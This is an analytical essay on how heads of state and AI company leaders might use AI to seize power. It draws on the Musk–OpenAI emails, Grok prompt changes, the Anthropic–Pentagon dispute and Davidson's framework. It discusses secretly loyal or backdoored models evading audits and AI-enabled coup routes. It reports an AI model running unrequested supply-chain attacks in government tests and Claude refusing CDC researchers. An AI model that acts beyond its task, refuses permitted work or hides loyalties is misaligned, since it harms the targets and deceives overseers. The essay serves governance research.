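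Fear of a rival's dictatorship is a much better argument for building AI than for seizing power with it. A founder with that fear could make a dictatorship less likely without becoming the dictator himself, by sharing his technology with other companies, helping a legislature write rules that bind everyone, or giving outsiders the means to stop him. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told an interviewer that he liked the theory that "it's only God if only one company or government controls it", and argued for spreading AI widely through open-source models. That position also suited Meta, which was giving its models away at the time. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told TIME that there is often a gap between AI companies' idealistic public statements and the business logic behind their decisions.

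Acting on the argument has so far created more competitors. The founders of OpenAI wanted an alternative to Google, Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. More competitors make it harder for any one company to gain exclusive access to the best AI, but they also give every founder more rivals to fear.

Incumbents can reason the same way about a foreign enemy or the domestic opposition. A president who believes his opponents will rig the next election may decide to rig it first, and he can present this to soldiers and officials as defending the country. A founder would find it harder to persuade them that his company must rule.

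### The OpenAI founders' emails

The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public some of what the company's leaders said to each other about absolute power, which outsiders rarely see. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that would raise money for their research. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

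Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI. Sutskever replied that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to him, and reminded him that he feared an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sutskever wrote that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could create one that avoided this. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI connected to his political goals.

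A week before Sutskever's email, Musk had written that he would control OpenAI at first but that this would change quickly. After the email, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk proposed in early 2018 to take control through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

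Both sides used these early disputes over control at the trial, as International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported. Musk argued that the others had betrayed a charitable mission and enriched themselves. Altman and his colleagues said Musk had known of their plans all along, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

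The court did not decide who was right about the mission. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jurors answered only questions about the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be hard to win, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). A separate xAI suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres has reached the same appeals court after two dismissals.

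The emails don't show that anyone planned to seize a state. People bargaining over a company have reason to make each other's demands sound sinister, and Sutskever and Brockman would have lost influence if Musk had won. Still, they raised the danger of dictatorship in private, years before the lawsuit. Musk had used "better us than them" as an argument against Google, and they applied the same reasoning to him. Founders who know each other well evidently don't trust each other with absolute control, so the rest of us have good reason not to rely on their intentions.

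### Small steps and decisive ones

Davidson told Filan that chief executives of AI companies will quite likely use their AI to gain a little more influence, because people naturally want a bit more power and these executives have the means to get it. He was less sure that a leading executive would ever do something egregious, such as ordering engineers to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. The executive might be unwilling to go that far, or the world might have put checks in place by then.

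Suppose a small step toward more power gains 5 points if it works and loses 1 if it fails. It is worth trying if the chance of success is above one in six. A decisive step puts everything at risk, so even people who want a lot more power will usually avoid it.

Davidson's example of a small step was Grok, xAI's chatbot. He said Musk was shamelessly changing its prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers, to promote political views he liked. The record is more complicated:

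- In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.
- In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, in breach of its policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees changing them without review.
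- In July 2025, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

None of these explanations involves Musk ordering the changes, and xAI didn't name the person responsible in May. Davidson's broader point has better evidence. In June 2025 Musk publicly complained that Grok was repeating the views of established media and said he was working on it. The New York Times later put the same political questions to different versions of Grok and found that by July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although some answers on social issues had moved to the left.

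An owner did push his AI towards his own politics, though less straightforwardly than Davidson implied. This is far from a coup, and newspaper owners have long done something similar. If xAI's account of May is true, that incident is worrying for a different reason, because one employee could change what a chatbot told a very large audience without anyone stopping him beforehand.

Incumbents can also seize power entirely through small steps, a process called executive aggrandizement. Davidson pointed out that a president who does this acts openly, so he has no secret to be exposed and risks little if one step fails. A company leader can gain a lot of influence gradually, but to seize power he would probably have to take at least one step that he couldn't defend if it became public.

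Small steps can also change what a leader has to lose. Baturo expects leaders who have reduced democratic freedoms to be more afraid of losing their immunity. Each abuse makes retirement more dangerous, which makes the next abuse more tempting. A chief executive who adjusts a chatbot's politics can change it back and apologise, but one who has built a secret loyalty into an AI system remains at risk of being caught. Davidson noted that a new testing method might expose the loyalty five years later if anyone had kept a copy of the system. The executive would therefore need to destroy the evidence or gain enough power that nobody could punish him.

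### Does holding power change people?

Holding power for a while might also make leaders more willing to abuse it, regardless of what sort of people win the post. The best experiments on this give people real power over each other's money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let some participants decide how much they and their followers would be paid. These leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how freely the leader could choose.

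In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom abused their position more. In the second, 240 people made repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

In other experiments, people only recall having power. In Galinsky and colleagues' *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), participants recalled either having power or being under someone else's, then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. About a third of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with about one in eight of the second. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but only 57 people took part, so the result depends on a few people's drawings.

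Power may not affect everyone in the same way. DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that thinking about power made people more selfish if being moral wasn't central to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no lasting protection. The results may differ because remembering power for a few minutes is different from using it repeatedly for gain.

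These experiments involved small sums and short periods, so we can't infer from them how ten years in charge of a government or an AI company would change someone. If the effect does grow with time, long-serving founders should worry us more than presidents who obey their term limits, though not necessarily more than presidents who have abolished them.

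## What each controls, and which can compel the other

Someone who decides that seizing power is worth the risk must do it with what he controls. Incumbents and company leaders control very different things, and each needs something the other has. The figures here are mostly for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### What an incumbent controls

A US president commands about 1.3 million active-duty troops, the federal police and the intelligence agencies, with a defence budget of roughly $900 billion a year. If he declares a national emergency, he can use more than a hundred special powers that Congress has written into law. The government also buys so much that he can pressure any company that wants its contracts. But city and state police answer to other politicians, and Congress controls the budget. A prime minister usually has a smaller army and can lose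 his job within days if his party stops supporting him.

An incumbent's orders also carry legal authority, and officials tend to follow them out of habit. On Friday 27 February 2026, Donald Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the next week. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP". Lin suspended Trump's order on 26 March and later found it unlawful, but by then agencies across the government had acted on it.

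Switching off a chatbot is a small request, and officials who comply with it might well refuse to help close Congress. Still, no company leader can get thousands of people outside his company to act on a single post.

### What a company leader controls

An AI company's most important possession is the weights of its models, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, but training a better one takes data centres that few organisations can afford. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) put the largest one operating in September, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

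The companies also have a lot of money. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In November the company raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the most any company had ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This money belongs to the company, so a chief executive who wanted to spend it on a plot would have to hide the spending from the company's accountants.

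An AI company can also influence what its users believe, though it can't order them to do anything. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people a week used ChatGPT, more than twice the population of the United States.

Technical staff are probably the hardest resource to replace. Few people know how to build the most capable models, and rival companies would readily hire most of them. A company leader's control over researchers is much less secure than a general's control over soldiers, because researchers, unlike soldiers, can legally quit.

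Finally, a company leader decides what to build, when to build it and who may use it. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had added six weeks of safety work to the development of each new model. The policy runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it. Another leader could use the same control over timing to keep a finished model to himself for six weeks.

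### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) named it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's own safety rules. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, although OpenAI plans to widen access gradually.

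The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such attacks spread by corrupting software that other people install. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs.

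OpenAI had a good reason for the restriction, since criminals would want such a tool, but it also gives a few people exclusive access to the model's full abilities. How much that would help a plotter depends on who else has a similar model. The British government had already examined Astra, and Anthropic had its own powerful cyber model, Claude Mythos, which it also restricted. The tests also show a risk for any company leader who hopes to use such a model in a plot, because a model that attacks targets nobody chose could expose him.

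Restricted models can be very useful to those who have them. Participants in Anthropic's pilot programme for Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm said used to take a larger team months. Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants have fixed, so the total may overstate the danger. Defenders found these flaws to repair them, but an attacker with sole access to such a model could have kept them secret and used them.

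### Turning resources into control of a state

None of these resources is enough on its own to control a state. The table lists what each gives its holder and what else the holder would need.

| Resource | Main holder | What it gives him | What he still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and police | Incumbent | The ability to arrest people and occupy buildings | People who will obey an illegal order |
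| Legal authority | Incumbent | Routine obedience from officials | Courts and officials who accept the order as lawful |
| Intelligence agencies | Incumbent | Early warning of opposition | Someone to act on it |
| Weights and computing power | Company leader | A huge amount of skilled machine work | Weapons, or access to the systems that control them |
| Technical staff | Company leader | The next, better model | Staff who stay and don't expose him |
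| Money | Company leader | Chips, lawyers, lobbyists and advertising | Anyone able to use force |
| Users | Company leader | Influence over opinion | A reason for them to act |

A company leader with $80 billion can't legally buy a tank brigade, and if he tried to raise a private army, the state would notice, and its army is much larger. The government could also get a court order freezing his accounts, and his bank would comply. Money helps most when it buys influence over people who already command force, such as a president who needs campaign funds.

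Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an afternoon and take the weights of every model stored there. Their commander could then run those models without the company's help. But an army can't train a model, and the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so the captured models would soon fall behind. To keep up, the government would need researchers, who might resign, work slowly or leave the country.

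The main thing an incumbent lacks is obedience to illegal orders, which AI could supply if it replaced the people who might refuse. A company leader has no means of physical force, and to get it he would have to put his AI into a government's weapons, police databases and offices. He can do much of this legally by selling the government his product. Military contracts therefore matter a great deal to both, and in 2026 one of them led to a public dispute.

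### The fight over Anthropic's contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks.

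Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the department did with Claude.

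In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. For three months Amodei exchanged draft terms and mostly polite emails with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

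An argument about a military operation made things worse. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's part in the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identified it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Defence officials took the question as a sign that the company might not be reliable in wartime. Amodei told them that Anthropic didn't object to the use of its tools in the operation, and the government didn't dispute in court that he had said so.

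On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

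Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon Trump issued his order to federal agencies, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase out Claude. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't cooperate during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a much wider ban than the law allowed.

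Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin's court in California heard the challenge to one designation and to the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation.

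Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. She also found that the government had not given the company a chance to respond first. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic fell well outside this definition, because it could not access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the department had it. Lin also stressed that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

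The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against court interference in wartime military procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

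The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks still counts as manipulating it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court also relied on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

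The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also held that the department had broken the law's notice rules, but that this had not affected the outcome.

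Lin has the better evidence on motive. Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years without anyone at the department calling it a risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the refused contract term clearly mattered too.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The California ruling still blocked one designation, but the other remained in force. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that "the government only had to win once". Defense Department contractors still had to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department when a contracting officer told them to. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had reported that the department was about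 to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

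The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. RedState, however, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had allowed, so either the terms had changed or one of these accounts is wrong.

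Other parts of the government were still willing to use Anthropic's technology. On 1 December unwire.hk reported that Mythos had become available to US public-sector cyber security teams through a government cloud service. Teams first had to pass Anthropic's vetting programme, so the company was deciding which of them could use one of its most powerful models, even though the Pentagon considered Anthropic too risky to use.

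### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Defense Department argued that a private supplier must not decide military policy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) argued that commanders face real uncertainty when the supplier of something they depend on keeps control over its lawful uses.

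This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier set its own rules, a commander would have to remember which of his systems might refuse which order. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the requirement would be absurd in a fast-moving battle. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

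He wanted limits on weapons that kill on their own because he thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control them and that a mistake could be terrible. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI makes possible. AI could read and cross-reference everything that 340 million people write. No agency has enough staff to do that, so lawmakers never had much reason to forbid it.

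As AI becomes more reliable, the argument about weapons gets weaker, but the argument about surveillance gets stronger. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law is out of date, and the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. A president planning a self-coup would want both a way to watch everyone and weapons that don't need soldiers. There is no evidence that anyone in the department wanted them for that purpose, but contracts that permit them would still be in force if a worse president took office.

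I think Anthropic was right to refuse, but I agree with Hegseth that a democracy shouldn't have to rely on a company to refuse. Congress could settle the matter by banning or permitting these uses. Until it does, whichever official and chief executive are negotiating will decide.

### Who compelled whom?

The government hurt Anthropic but didn't get what it asked for. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic hadn't publicly given up either restriction, and Hegseth hadn't carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of the company's revenue. The designation was a much bigger threat because it worried other customers, more than a hundred of whom contacted Anthropic about it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares.

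Anthropic couldn't compel the government either. The military reportedly used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping it. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract and could go to court. Going to court helps only if the government obeys the ruling, and in this case the agencies expected to follow the judge's orders.

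The government could be tough because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, although some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. One company's refusal doesn't stop a government from getting what it wants if a competitor will help. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, its refusal would have been far more powerful, but the government would also have been far more tempted to take the model by force.

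### Why a later dispute could go differently

Neither side used AI against the other, so the dispute can't show what would happen if one of them did. Claude was a useful tool that the department could replace within months. A government couldn't so easily replace a system that ran most of its offices and weapons, and by then the company that built it might know more about how the state worked than any minister.

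Control over deployed models could change too. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or disable Claude, but that was because the department had installed it as a fixed copy on systems the company couldn't reach. If the military instead relied on a model running in the company's own data centres, a chief executive could cut off access during an operation. He might also hide a loyalty to himself in the model before delivering it. The department tests each new model, but nobody knows whether its tests would catch a loyalty that a skilled team had tried to hide.

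Anthropic sought to limit the use of its own product openly and through the courts. A company leader trying to seize power would be more likely to accept every contract term, because that would get his AI into the most sensitive systems. The Pentagon's suspicion of suppliers that object publicly does not protect it from such a leader.

### Will governments take control?

Some people think company leaders will never get the chance to seize power, because governments will take control of advanced AI once they understand what is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some kind of artificial general intelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that any start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

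Nuclear weapons are a good precedent for government control of a powerful technology. The US government paid for the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 Congress gave it a monopoly over the materials to make more. But the government owned that technology from the start, and no private company had hundreds of millions of customers for it. Taking over an existing industry is harder. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back.

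The prediction comes true only if a government notices how powerful AI has become, wants to control it, has the means to do so and acts in time. Even if each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 41%.

Noticing is probably the easiest step for a government, at least while companies cooperate. British officials tested Astra before its public release, and Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. But a company leader planning to seize power would have good reason to hide the company's best model.

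Whether a government would want to control an AI company is less certain. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", so he evidently saw its value, but he wanted to use it without restrictions and showed little interest in running the company that made it. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and he promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A government that fears losing a race with China may prefer to leave its companies alone even if it understands the danger.

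The clearest step towards government control came a few days later. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a matter of national security. But a new title doesn't give anyone the legal power to command a company or inspect its models. The Force could grow into the national project that Aschenbrenner expects, or could remain an office that coordinates other offices.

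I think governments will probably take much more control over how the most powerful AI is used, because they have already started to demand it in their contracts. They probably won't take full control of the companies within the next few years, unless a disaster or a war changes the politics. Even partial control would make a coup by a company harder, because officials inside the company would be more likely to notice it.

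Government control usually means control by the executive. If the government took over an AI company, the sitting president would add the model weights, the data centres and perhaps the researchers to the army he already commands. This would reduce the danger from company leaders but increase the danger from the president, or from whoever he appointed to run the project.

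## How each could use AI to take power

AI could give an incumbent the obedience they lack and a company leader the force they lack. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. An incumbent would rely mostly on singular loyalty, and a company leader on the other two.

### The three risk factors

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution it works for. Unlike a human official, it could put a leader's orders first every time. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because many people will press for government AI to follow the law. But leaders may press harder for loyalty to themselves, since even a leader who isn't considering a coup benefits from staff who do exactly what he says.

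It is also hard to specify what an AI official should do instead. The official might have to decide how much legal risk to accept, or whom to obey when a president and a court disagree about the law. A simple rule, such as following the leader when in doubt, works well except when the leader is breaking the law.

An AI with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to advance someone else's interests while appearing to work for its employer. A human spy does the same from a single post, but copies of one compromised model could fill a whole ministry. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, which produce a fixed action in particular circumstances, from broad ones, which lead the AI to look for chances to help that person in everything it does. A coup would probably need a fairly broad loyalty, because nobody can plan every step of a coup in advance.

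Exclusive access means that a few people have sole use of AI much stronger than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer organisations to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027. Access could narrow inside each organisation too. A company may let only a few employees use its most dangerous models, but its chief executive can usually exempt himself from such limits.

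Each risk factor makes the others worse. A chief executive whose AI research systems openly obey him can order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model without human help. If his AI is also much better than the auditors' AI, the auditors are less likely to find that loyalty. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get obedient machines into the army. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a model could do its best work for the person it secretly serves and worse work for everyone else.

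### The executive route

An elected leader can start with the reasonable-sounding demand that the army's machines obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that a president could point out that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If machines replace those operators and the AI still just follows instructions, no one will be left to refuse an illegal order.

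According to Castro (2026), *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the Pentagon argued that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and doesn't need to be built into a supplier's AI. That is reasonable while the department's own staff still make the decisions, but risky for weapons that work alone. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, says a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" dropped a requirement that their operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording leaves some doubt about what the memo changed.

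This step works only if the AI is good enough for the army to want it and nobody with a say in the purchase insists on a different rule. Suppliers could refuse, but every capable one would have to do so. Congress could also legislate. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes several bills from 2026, including one by Senator Adam Schiff that would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority whenever autonomous weapons use force. Senator Mark Kelly added a similar provision to the annual defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. In October, the Center for American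 Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add robust limits to that bill.

These proposals mainly address machines that kill without a human decision, but in a self-coup the president makes that decision. Requiring a human to authorise force helps only if many officers hold that authority and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

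A crisis makes it easier to skip such precautions. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power pushes an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. The robots therefore obey some of the head of state's illegal orders, although nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

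The Pentagon wants to buy autonomous weapons quickly. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said it was asking for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). She warned that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its policy wasn't written for. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. An update could make the policy stricter or looser.

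Unclear law can have the same effect as a crisis. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one. Filan noted that the Supreme Court tends to go by the text. Some lawyers hold that the president personally controls the whole executive branch, and a president could use that view to argue for machines that obey him. This step fails if Congress or the courts settle the question before the machines are in service, which is more likely in peacetime.

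People can refuse orders unless AI has replaced them. A president who still needs pilots, mechanics and police officers needs their consent, even if AI helps them do their jobs. In 2026 the general in charge of US operations against Iran said that AI helped his forces sift data but that humans remained responsible for decisions on the use of force.

A president wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. Davidson suggested that 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots must not act when the law is unclear would stop the other 90% from defending the constitution, even though the rule seems safe.

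Civilian agencies could lose their ability to refuse in a similar way. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI inspectors and lawyers, a president could have every minor tax and licensing rule enforced, but only against his opponents, and no official would have to agree to pick the targets. He can already try to replace officials with more compliant people, and AI would reduce the number he needs. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that some members of Congress see recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated.

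In Davidson's account, the president then ignores one check on his power after another, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop him. His machines probably clear protesters without shooting many people, because he still benefits from looking legitimate. Officials who refuse to cooperate lose their jobs or go to jail. The plan can still fail if state governments keep their own police forces, or if the economy depends on workers who can strike.

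Davidson thinks obedient machines could be enough for a self-coup, even without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious once the army obeys. He is much less sure that an AI strategist would be enough without the machines. He was surprised by how persuasive AI had become but expected skill at political strategy to come later. An AI can check immediately whether its code works, but finding out whether a political plan worked may take years.

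### The company route

A company leader has far fewer people to replace than a president does, but they include almost everyone who understands his technology. He also has a good commercial reason to replace them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company training an AI to work as an engineer and follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers decide that these would hurt productivity. The AI would then help build another AI that is secretly loyal to the leader, because doing so may not be illegal.

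This works only if AI can do the whole job, including choosing experiments and noticing when the results look wrong. If it does 95% of the work, the people doing the rest can still see what the company is building. They may also object long before the last of them leaves, because researchers who see colleagues replaced by systems that obey only the chief executive will have a reason to go to a journalist and less to lose by doing so.

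The next step is to narrow access to the best models. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and perhaps never release some of them. In April 2025 they found little sign of rules governing this internal use. A leader could plausibly claim that a model was too dangerous to release, since companies sometimes have good reason to restrict a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

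Restricting a model gives its owner little advantage if a rival has one just as good. The plotter needs a large lead, which could come from AI that speeds up AI research. A six-month lead is modest when progress is slow, but it could be enormous if AI systems can do years of research in that time. This step fails if rivals automate their research at about the same time, or if a government insists on testing internal models.

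The leader then has to get a hidden loyalty into the company's AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for such a loyalty to cause a catastrophe. Training must produce the intended loyalty, the AI must be able to hide it, and the AI must be capable enough and in the right places to do serious harm.

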